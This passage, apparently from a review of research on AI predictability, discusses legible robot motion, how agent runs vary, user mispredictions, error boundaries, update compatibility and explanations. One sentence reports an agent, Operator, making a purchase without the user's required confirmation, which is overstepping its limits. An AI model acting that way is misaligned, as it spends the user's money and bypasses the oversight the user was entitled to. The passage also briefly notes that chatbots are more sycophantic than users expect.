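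Participants in this experiment still needed to predict which cup the robot would reach for, and legible motion helped them do so. The experiment therefore does not show that people can do without being able to predict a robot. "Predictable" here describes the path an observer would expect if she knew the goal, and in the test order the participants did not know it. If the robot had announced the colour first, the exaggerated swing would have given them no new information.

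Participants also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the direct one, and some called the direct path inefficient. They seem to have decided afterwards that they would have expected the movement they found easiest to work with. In an online follow-up, 16 people who had no tea to prepare thought about the movement they expected before they saw the videos, and they chose the direct path about 70% of the time. Asking people whether a system was predictable may therefore measure how well the work went. It is safer to ask them for a prediction, as Fisac and colleagues did.

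Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a path could stray from what observers expected. Exaggeration within that limit made the motion more legible, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's intent. This fits the office-robot study described earlier, in which a very roundabout path hid the robot's goal.

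### Determinism, consistency and reliability

Predictability depends on the observer as well as the system. People often call a system predictable when they mean that it is deterministic, consistent or reliable, which are properties of the system alone.

A deterministic system always produces the same output from exactly the same input, but people may still be unable to predict what it will do. The robot that takes the shortest route can be deterministic, yet people who had watched it visit one target often could not say where it would go next, because the shortest route is hard to work out mentally. A deterministic system can also be very sensitive to small changes in its input. A chatbot might respond differently to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and a customer who considers these the same request could not foresee the difference.

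A consistent system behaves in much the same way each time it repeats a task, even if it is not strictly deterministic. In the tea experiment, the robot fetched the cups in the same order in all three test rounds, but only one of the 18 participants noticed. That participant's third round used the confusing functional motion, but he or she needed almost no time to identify the cup. The others saw the same order but did not benefit from it, because consistency makes a system predictable only to people who have learned its pattern.

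Reliability, in the ordinary sense, means doing the job properly and consistently. A delivery robot that brings every parcel on time by a route nobody can guess is reliable but unpredictable. A booking assistant that fails whenever a customer asks to change a name is unreliable, but staff soon learn to expect the failure.

Engineers sometimes define these terms differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats predictability as one component of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety. It defines predictability as how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, as does *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). An agent could score perfectly on this measure even if the person watching it could not tell what it would do next.

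### How much AI agents vary between runs

An AI agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Its user often acts as a supervisor. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the required confirmation from its user.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the study set the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word instead of sampling among several. This should remove the randomness, but the runs still differed because computers round numbers during a calculation, and the rounding can change with the order of operations or with how many other users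 the server is handling. A tiny difference in rounding may change a word, and after that the whole course of the task.

The score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem.

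The agents' actions varied too. Rabanser and colleagues compared how often each type of action occurred in different runs, and then the order of the actions. Agents used similar types of action from run to run but in different orders. This variation limits how well anyone can predict them. If an agent's most common sequence occurs in 40% of its runs, even an observer who knows the agent perfectly can predict the full sequence at most 40% of the time.

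How much variation in an agent's behavior matters depends on what its supervisor needs to predict. She can ignore whether a customer-service agent looks up the booking before or after the refund policy, but not whether it sometimes issues the refund before checking the policy. Agents also varied widely in how much computation they used, especially on the general-assistant tasks, so a user may struggle to predict what a job will cost.

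### How well people foresee what AI systems will do

Variation between runs limits how well even an ideal observer can predict an AI system's output, and real users predict less well than that. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make choices in nine economic problems, such as deciding how much of 100 tokens to gamble or to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice a chatbot would make on behalf of a human user in those nine problems and a tenth. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true answer, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

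In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict their own choices: those who would give away more expected the chatbot to give away more. He and colleagues express the two errors in one formula, in which a person's prediction is

ρ × (her own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (the average human choice) + *r* × (the AI's deviation from that average).

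Someone who predicts correctly has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. For example, a person might give away 20 tokens when the average is 40 and the AI system gives 50. With ρ = 0.4 and *r* = 0.3 (invented values), she predicts 8 + 24 + 3 = 35 tokens. She expects the system to be less generous than the average person, although it is more generous.

People with more AI experience did not make better predictions. In a later experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices. They relied on their own preferences about as much as the earlier participants had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. Assuming that others are similar to oneself works fairly well for predicting people, who often are similar, but less well for predicting a language model.

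He and colleagues also show mathematically how such errors can make a better system more harmful. Suppose that the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best choice, and that a user loses 1 on average by taking a default option. An AI system's choices are always off by 2.1, but she perceives only half of any error (*r* = 0.5). She expects to lose about 1.10 by delegating, so she doesn't. The developer then reduces the error to 1.9. Unless she would lose less by studying the problem herself, she now delegates, expecting to lose about 0.90, but actually loses 3.61. The experiment did not test this result, since participants made predictions but never decided whether to delegate.

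GPT-4o is an old model, and it answered without reasoning first. Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think that people's tendency to predict the choice they would make themselves will last longer, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same answer.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) found a similar mix of insight and bias when people predicted a chatbot's character from its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. Their predictions tracked the differences between prompts, but they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be. The study compared the predictions with how strongly each trait was activated inside the model, so it is less direct evidence about what the chatbot would write.

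Unlike those two studies, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to predict an agent's next action. Participants watched part of the agent's behaviour without knowing what pattern it followed, made a prediction, read an explanation and predicted again. They did better after explanations from the paper's own method than with no explanation. The same test would suit agents that browse the web or handle bookings, whose users seem to have trouble with more basic predictions. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users were often unsure what an agent could do or when they would have to take over from it. Some thought they had to break a task into steps and assign them one at a time, while others were surprised by how much the agent did from a short request. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes helping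 users form an accurate mental model of an agent as an open problem.

The users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* formed their idea of the agents mainly from the results they got. This is reasonable when a machine behaves consistently. But if an agent completes a task on Monday and fails at the same task on Tuesday, a user who saw only one attempt will get the wrong idea of the agent.

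## Predictable errors: knowing when a system will fail

Someone who takes an AI system's advice mainly needs to predict whether that advice is wrong. Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function *f* that assigns "true" to each case the system gets right and "false" to the rest. The system's decision boundary instead divides cases by the output they receive. For the readmission tool, the decision boundary separates patients it predicts will be readmitted from the rest, while the error boundary separates patients with correct predictions from those with incorrect ones.

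The doctor's mental model *m* is her estimate of *f*. She accepts a mistaken forecast if she marks a "false" case "true", and overrides a correct one if she marks a "true" case "false".

### What makes errors easy to learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal et al.) proposes that three properties affect how well people can learn where a system fails: parsimony, stochasticity and the number of features that describe each case.

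An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. If a tool fails only for older patients with high blood pressure, a doctor has to remember one combination of two conditions. If it also fails for younger patients with low blood pressure, the doctor has to remember two combinations, so the boundary is less parsimonious.

Stochasticity is the extent to which errors depart from the rule. If the tool fails for every young patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is slightly stochastic. One possible cause is that developers often keep a model simple so that it works on new cases, which can make it wrong on some cases near its decision boundary. The doctor may also lack the information that separates the failures from the successes, as with the test results she has not read. Finally,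 the outcome may depend partly on chance, since no record can show that a patient will fall on the stairs next week.

The more features a system has, the more rules a person has to consider. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 possible rules that combine two conditions, and ten features allow 180. Adding features may make a system more accurate but also make its errors harder to learn.

Making the error boundary more parsimonious can also make it more stochastic, because a shorter rule may ignore exceptions.

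### The CAJA game

Bansal and colleagues tested the three properties with CAJA, an online game set on an assembly line. Players decided whether each object was defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, since the expected gain and loss are equal at 80% (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16).

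The game assigned defects at random, so nobody could learn to recognize them. Players could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed, from features such as an object's size, shape and colour. The researchers hired 25 people on Mechanical Turk for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who were not trying. That left about 19 per condition. The exclusion may also have removed some who tried and failed, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

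Players learned from experience, but with setbacks. In one player's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice on small blue circles. After several losses she began to override those too, then made another mistake on a red one. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Eventually she worked out that Marvin failed on small circles whatever their colour.

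Her early rule was too narrow, but a player could also form one that was too broad, such as overriding Marvin on every small object. That mistake cost less, because an unnecessary override gave up 4 cents while a wrong acceptance lost 16.

Scores were higher when Marvin's errors followed one combination of conditions rather than two, and they generally fell as the number of visible features rose. But adding a condition to a single combination raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. A longer rule can therefore help the team by confining the errors to fewer cases.

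To test stochasticity, the researchers varied how often Marvin failed on objects that fitted the rule and on objects that did not:

| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | How players did |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Improved with practice |
| 85% | 0% | Improved with practice |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, but often distrusted Marvin when it was right |
| 85% | 15% | Barely improved; about half chose correctly |

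In the last row, a player who knew the rule and followed it would have chosen correctly 85% of the time, yet players stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this. When Marvin is right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never fails on them. Players therefore had much less to gain from learning this boundary, and some may have sensibly stopped relying on Marvin. The result shows that scattered errors undermine reliance, but it does not show how much of the problem was difficulty learning the boundary.

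The game may make error boundaries seem more important than they are, because it differs from real work in three ways. Marvin was a script whose errors followed a formula, but a real system's errors may fit no short rule. Players could not judge a recommendation on its merits, as a doctor can when a forecast looks wrong for her patient. They also had a "compute" button that was never wrong, while a doctor who overrides a forecast may be mistaken.

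Players also had many errors to learn from. At 80% accuracy, Marvin made about 15 mistakes in 75 rounds, and players got feedback straight away. A doctor using a tool that is 98% accurate would see only one or two mistakes in the same number of cases. Rare errors do less harm in total, but people may find it harder to learn where they occur.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that researchers have rarely compared the effects of different error patterns, so there is little other evidence to compare with the CAJA experiments. For now, the CAJA results suggest that when two systems are equally accurate, people will probably work better with the one whose errors follow a simple and dependable rule.

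### When an update moves the errors

An update can make a good mental model wrong, as in the example of the doctor who had learned to trust forecasts for elderly patients. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. They call an AI update locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and she trusted it. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, which makes it safe for users with any mental model.

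Few updates meet the global standard, so they also define a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

The score is 1 if the update adds no new errors and 0 if the new version fails wherever the old one succeeded.

In the earlier illustration with 1,000 patients, the new system got 930 of the old one's 950 correct cases right, a score of 98%, yet the team's accuracy fell. Twenty new errors among younger patients whom the old system got right would have given the same score without lowering the team's accuracy. A high score therefore does not guarantee that an update is harmless, because the harm depends on whether the new errors fall where people have stopped checking. Only local compatibility captures this, but a developer with thousands of users cannot easily find out what each of them trusts.

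The researchers tested updates in a 150-round CAJA game. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. One group received a compatible update, which only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it had previously got right. Players with the compatible update earned more than they would have with no update. Players with the incompatible update earned less, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to relearn when it would fail.

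This confirms that greater accuracy can make a team worse, but under these payoffs it could have helped only a little. Someone who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the difference adds up to 15 cents, so a single mistaken acceptance, costing 16 cents, would cancel the whole benefit of the update. Performance also settled again once players had adjusted. Compatibility therefore matters most when mistakes have serious consequences or when updates come so often that people never fully adjust.

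Ordinary training alone does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict whether offenders would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die. The older model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the newer one from 5,000. They used two standard methods, logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

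Logistic regression on hospital deaths had the lowest compatibility score, 0.40, which means the new model was wrong about 60% of the patients the old one had got right. Yet the new model was better at ranking patients by risk. It had a 77% chance of placing a patient who died above one who survived, up from 68% for the old model. The ranking can improve despite the new errors because it does not depend on the cut-off that turns a patient's risk into a yes-or-no prediction. The neural network scored 0.76 on the same task, and the other scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. Going from 200 to 5,000 training examples is a much bigger change than most updates, so these figures probably overstate the disruption from a typical update.

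To make updates more compatible, the researchers changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. They added a penalty called dissonance, which equals the new model's ordinary loss in cases the old model got right and zero in all other cases. The total is

*L*_c = *L* + λ × *dissonance*,

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. In effect, the loss in a case the old model got right is multiplied by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, a new error costs twice as much as an error that the old model also made. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this pushes it towards copying the old model's mistakes.

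Raising λ improved compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy and later with more. A developer could therefore remove some of the new errors without losing much accuracy, but not all of them. For the rest, Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining to users how the model has changed. Retraining users would take less effort if there were fewer changes to explain.

### Negative flips in language models

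Updates to language models cause the same problem. A negative flip occurs when the old version answers a question correctly and the new version gets it wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from two versions of the Qwen model. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, the old version correctly chose the blue whale, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

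Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured flips in small language models adapted to particular tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and adapted the new model in the same way, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of all answers flipped from right to wrong, equivalent to a compatibility score of 0.86, and slightly more flipped from wrong to right. A user who judged the update by its average accuracy would have missed nearly all of this change. The new model shared many of the old one's strengths, since about 20% of answers would have flipped from right to wrong if the two versions' errors had been unrelated.

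Flips were less common when an update brought a large improvement. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy on the same test by eight percentage points, and 3.1% of answers flipped from right to wrong. Flips were rarer partly because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to make new ones. Small, frequent updates may therefore unsettle users more than an occasional large one, relative to the improvement they bring.

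Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both versions of a model are wrong but give different answers. A user may have learned to work around a familiar mistake, such as by checking the one calculation that always comes out wrong. This stops working when the mistake changes, even though the model is no less accurate.

Their remedy is to train the new model a little further on the same task. For each word or part of a word, training keeps the model close to the new version if its prediction is already correct, and pulls it towards the old version if not. This reduced the Llama flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of answers, a fall of about 40%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Higher accuracy accounts for some of the reduction, but total errors fell by only about a quarter, so the method also changed which answers were still wrong.

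The benefit was much smaller for most of the Phi updates, and on one test the number of flips rose slightly. When the old model solved only 3% of a set of school mathematics problems, making the new model more like it reduced accuracy by three percentage points. The models date from 2023 and earlier, and the researchers did not test whether users noticed fewer surprises.

If developers cannot prevent every flip, they might at least warn people about the answers most at risk. Sheng and Lu tested this for five updates between similar models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tasks. They compared several warning signs, some based on how confident one version was in its answer and others on how differently the two versions treated the same question. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranked a random flip as riskier than a random answer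 that stayed correct, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

No sign worked well on every kind of task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85 on the larger test. Differences between the versions added useful information more often on code and harder mathematics. Flips were not just the questions the old model had found difficult. The old model's confidence gave some warning on multiple-choice questions, but little or none on most of the programming updates.

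The scores also depended on knowing that the old answer was right, which nobody knows when asking a new question. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on the larger multiple-choice test. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear overall gain, 1.8 percentage points on a small set of programming problems. In the other two, this repaired some flips but lost roughly as many correct new answers.

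These are small models with any step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, so larger models may behave differently. But the warning signs came from inside the models. Users see only the answers, so they have even less evidence of an error, unless they know the subject well enough to recognize one.

### Predicting validity case by case

CAJA players had to learn Marvin's errors by themselves, but people can also get a forecast of a system's errors from another program. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field of research around such forecasts. It uses "validity" for whatever makes an outcome good, such as a correct answer or a safe journey. The goal is to predict validity for each case before the system runs, not to predict everything the system does. For example, a passenger in an autonomous car needs to know whether it will get her home safely,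 but she doesn't need to know when it will brake.

In one example, six autonomous cars each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One has trouble only on winding roads and another only in fog, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather can tell when to drive herself. Two more have failures that depend on both conditions in a fairly simple way. The last two fail in patterns that neither condition explains simply, so the same success rate is much less useful to her.

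Zhou and colleagues call the program that makes these forecasts an assessor. It estimates the probability *p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*) that the outcome will be valid (*V*) for a particular case *i*, system *s* and user *u*. A system's unpredictability is the lowest average error that any assessor in a chosen family *F* can achieve:

*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F* of the average of *S*(*p̂*, *v*),

where *v* is what actually happens and *S* measures the error of the forecast. A common choice for *S* is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a system succeeds at random in 70% of cases that look identical, the best possible forecast is always 70%, which gives a score of 0.21. No assessor can do better without information that distinguishes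 the cases.

Under the formula, predictability depends on who or what is predicting. *F* could be all computer programs, all simple formulas with two inputs, or people. *Beyond Accuracy* is about the case where *F* is people. An error boundary too complicated for a person may be easy for a program, and the person can benefit if the program warns her.

Zhou and colleagues report several successful assessors. One forecast whether versions of GPT-3 would reformat data correctly. Rejecting tasks with less than a 1% forecast chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised accuracy from 55.2% on the full set to 69.2% on the remaining tasks. Another assessor used ratings of each question's demands on 18 scales, such as knowledge and quantitative reasoning. Across 15 language models, the assessor had on average an 84% chance of ranking a question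 the model got right above one the model got wrong. On kinds of task the assessor had not seen in training, the average was 81%.

A language model's own confidence can also be used to predict whether it will succeed. The GPT-3 models' confidence was a slightly more accurate predictor than the separate assessor, but it was available only after the model had run, so it saved no computation on tasks that would fail. Zhou and colleagues also report that later stages of training, which adjust a model to human preferences, can make its confidence a less accurate predictor of whether it is right.

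#### Simple systems can fail unpredictably

Keeping a system simple can make its actions predictable, but it does not necessarily make its errors predictable in any useful way. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments. Suppose it sends every complaint to department 4. Anyone can predict what it will do, but to predict which complaints it will send to the right place, one has to know which complaints belong in department 4, and that is part of the problem the program was supposed to solve.

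The paper's figures for this example are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues define predictability here as the probability of correctly forecasting whether the system will be right. They give 70% for the constant program, which is right 15% of the time, and 20% for a program that chooses departments at random and is right 20% of the time. Yet anyone who always forecast failure would be correct 85% of the time for the constant program and 80% for the random one. The argument about simplicity still holds after this correction, but a forecaster's success rate alone can make a bad system look predictable, so a forecast is useful to the doctor only if it separates good outputs from bad ones.

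#### Should predictability come before performance?

Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance, because trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on it. Their argument is clearest for control. A driver expected to take over in difficult conditions cannot do so safely unless she can tell early enough that those conditions are coming. Otherwise, her presence gives a false sense of security. To decide liability, a court may need to know whether anyone could have foreseen an accident on a foggy mountain road.

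A system that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. Zhou and colleagues accept this objection, and elsewhere they make the weaker claim that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems is better. They recommend weighing predictability and performance together. In a competition for agents that navigate a virtual environment, one entrant was more accurate than another but much less predictable, and they suggest that the less accurate agent might be the better choice.

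The weaker claim is hard to dispute, but the stronger one depends on what people do with a forecast. If people cannot act on a warning, because they have no time or no alternative to the system, fewer errors are better than more predictable ones. If a competent person can take over, an error she can see coming may do very little harm. The examples in the paper show how accurately assessors can forecast success, but they do not test the stronger claim, because they do not compare the decisions people make with a predictable system to those they make with a more accurate one.

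### How people generalize from a few answers

Most people who use a language model have no assessor, so they infer what else the model can do from the few answers they see. This works reasonably well with a human colleague, because someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add up a bill.

A question's difficulty is a useful but imperfect guide to whether a language model will answer it wrongly. In a 2024 *Nature* study, which Zhou and colleagues summarize, people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted well whether GPT and LLaMA models would answer it correctly. But people made poor use of this knowledge when they had to spot and reject wrong answers, and they still missed errors.

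Zhou and colleagues also describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people judge an AI system as they would a person. One mistake on a question they thought easy made people distrust the system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much, though neither result was strong evidence of its real strengths. Their forecasts of its success had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than predicting 50% every time. A well-calibrated forecaster would have scored 0.15. Many people then gave the system either every task or none, although dividing the tasks would have worked better. The researchers found the same tendency in a test with a real parenting chatbot.

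These results are compatible with the *Nature* study. Models may fail more often on harder questions overall, even though a single answer is weak evidence about the next one. People seem to err by drawing a firm conclusion from one example.

A language model's abilities also change from one version to the next. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes the line between what these models can and cannot do as invisible and moving. It cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 did better than those who did not on tasks within its abilities, and worse on tasks outside them. The consultants evidently could not always tell which tasks GPT-4 could handle.

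One model now does many kinds of work, so people may also carry expectations from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied this with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant did three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI system: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the system's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks between participants.

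Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the system answer, and then saw the correct answer and the system's answer. They also estimated the chance that the system would be right next time.

Their expectations did carry over from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a participant's final estimate of the system's accuracy in one task went with about 3 additional points in their first estimate in the next. So someone who finished the picture questions believing the system was 85% accurate would start the grammar task with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who had finished at 45%. In an alternative analysis, the effect was about 4 points for every 10.

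Participants had some reason to generalize across tasks, because they believed they were dealing with one system, and good performance at one task can be some evidence of general ability. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task, but that standard is too strict. Generalizing misled participants in this experiment because they did not know that the researchers had fixed the accuracy of each task separately. The experiment shows that people generalize across tasks, but not that they would be wrong to do so with every real system.

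Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. The researchers asked each participant how much one right or wrong answer would change her estimate. From her reply they worked out how much weight she gave to her starting belief, and so how far she should move after each answer. For example, suppose a participant starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen four answers, 2.4 of them right. After one wrong answer, the total is 2.4 right out of 5, so her estimate should fall to 48%. If she moved half as far, she would stop at 54%.

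This caution seems to conflict with the sharp reactions that Dreyfuss and Raux found, perhaps because people in the two studies were reacting to different things. Dreyfuss and Raux compared answers to easy and hard questions, whereas Biswas and colleagues measured how estimates changed over a series of answers, regardless of difficulty. A user might adjust slowly to ordinary mistakes but still lose faith in a system that fails at something she thinks a child could do.

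Participants were more likely to let the system answer if they thought it was more accurate, and less likely if they were more confident in themselves. The system's actual accuracy in the previous task affected their starting estimates only through what they believed about it. Slow learning can therefore lead directly to poor reliance, especially when a user moves from a task the system does well to one it does badly.

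Biswas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing users a record of the system's performance on the task, such as the number of factual answers checked and found correct in the current session. This would help people decide which tasks to delegate, but not which answers to check within a task. Their experiment could not have shown whether people learn which answers to check, because the errors within each task were random and there was no error boundary to find.

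## Explainability, and why it guarantees neither

People who cannot foresee a system's errors may hope that an explanation will help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to provide one. Developers can build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a scoring sheet on which each risk factor adds a fixed number of points. Or they can build a model of any complexity and explain its outputs afterwards, for example by fitting a simple formula that imitates the model on cases similar to the one being explained. A language model can also write a justification of its own answer.

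An explanation added to a model may be wrong about it because it is a separate account, whereas a readable model is its own explanation. But even a true explanation may describe behaviour that people did not expect and could not have foreseen.

### A readable model that contradicted doctors

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital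 that followed the rule would have sent them home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

The rule was explainable, but it was inexplicable to anyone who expected the model to share a doctor's view of asthma. The rule also did not show why the data contained the pattern, which people had to work out from what they knew about hospitals.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible kind of readable model on the pneumonia data. It gives each patient a risk score,

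score = baseline + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ),

where each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f*ⱼₖ covers a pair of features. Anyone can plot the curves and see what each contributes. The score converts to a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a baseline of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death, and a feature that adds 1 point raises the risk to 23%. This model also scored asthma as lowering the risk.

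Whether that score is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for insurers but unfit for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with their usual care, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how they would fare without it.

A readable model can also be unpredictable. Caruana and colleagues trained the same kind of model to forecast hospital readmission from 3,956 features. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, mainly because the patient had already been hospitalized 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can easily follow that reasoning when she sees it, but she could not memorize thousands of curves and use them to work out the model's forecasts in advance.

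Conversely, people can predict a familiar device without any explanation. Office workers know how long the lift doors stay open, though few could explain how the controller works. Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, cite their own earlier finding that people need to understand a technology in less detail as they get used to it.

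### Telling people the facts they are missing

Explanations can make a system more explicable if they change what people expect. Planning researchers have developed this idea for cases where the plan an observer expects is impossible or too inefficient. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own plan and tells the observer the facts that make that plan look right. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) defines a complete explanation as a set of facts that, once added to the observer's mental model, leaves no plan that seems more efficient to her than the robot's.

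Their example is a robot searching a building after a disaster while its commander waits outside with an old map. Rubble blocks the corridor she expects it to use, so it takes a detour. The robot could send her every difference between her map and the real building, but that may be more than she can absorb. It could send only the facts about the actions in its plan, which would show that the detour is possible but perhaps not that it is the best route. Or it could look for the smallest complete explanation, which here may be just that the corridor is blocked.

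The smallest explanation can stop justifying the robot's plan once the robot reveals something else. Suppose it later mentions that a collapsed wall has opened a shortcut. The commander may now think the earlier detour was a mistake, because the robot never told her about the rubble further along the shortcut. The robot can prevent this by choosing explanations that will remain valid whatever else it reveals, but these may be longer.

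Explaining takes time and attention, while conforming to expectations raises the plan's cost. Chakraborti and colleagues report averages for three kinds of plan. The robot's most efficient plans had a cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 facts, compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and required explaining one, and plans that matched the observer's expectations had a cost of 16 and required no explanation. The averages come from different sets of problems, but as an illustration we can treat them as three options for one problem. If *w* is the cost of communicating one fact, in the same units as the plan's cost, the total is the plan's cost plus *w* times the number of facts.

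| Cost of communicating one fact (*w*) | Efficient plan | Compromise plan | Expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8** | 9.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 15.5 | **12.5** | 16 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 18.5 | **16** |

The efficient plan is best when the penalty for explaining a fact is below 2, and the expected plan is best when it is above 7.5. A robot might therefore explain itself to a commander when she has time to listen, and do what she expects when she is busy. If the expected plan is impossible, the robot has to explain or surprise her.

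Chakraborti and colleagues tested such explanations in two small studies. In the first, 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map to justify a route. Most of those with no limit on their markings showed every difference, while most of those asked to use as little information as possible produced the smallest complete explanation, much as the algorithm would.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly, and most participants said that their trust in the robot had grown. Participants asked less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues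 attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. An observer may have all the relevant facts and still struggle to see that a plan is the best one.

Understanding an explanation also takes effort, so *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) suggests spreading it over the course of the plan. In the paper's example, a voice assistant waits until a man is about to make coffee to tell him there are no beans, and until he needs to call a taxi to tell him his car has broken down. In a simulated task with a rover, people found explanations given in instalments less mentally demanding than the alternatives and much preferred them.

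These explanations worked in a setting where the facts were enough to show whether the answer was right. Someone who learns which corridors are blocked can check that a route is the shortest. It is harder for the doctor to check the readmission forecast, because she can know the factors behind it and still not know whether the patient will come back.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

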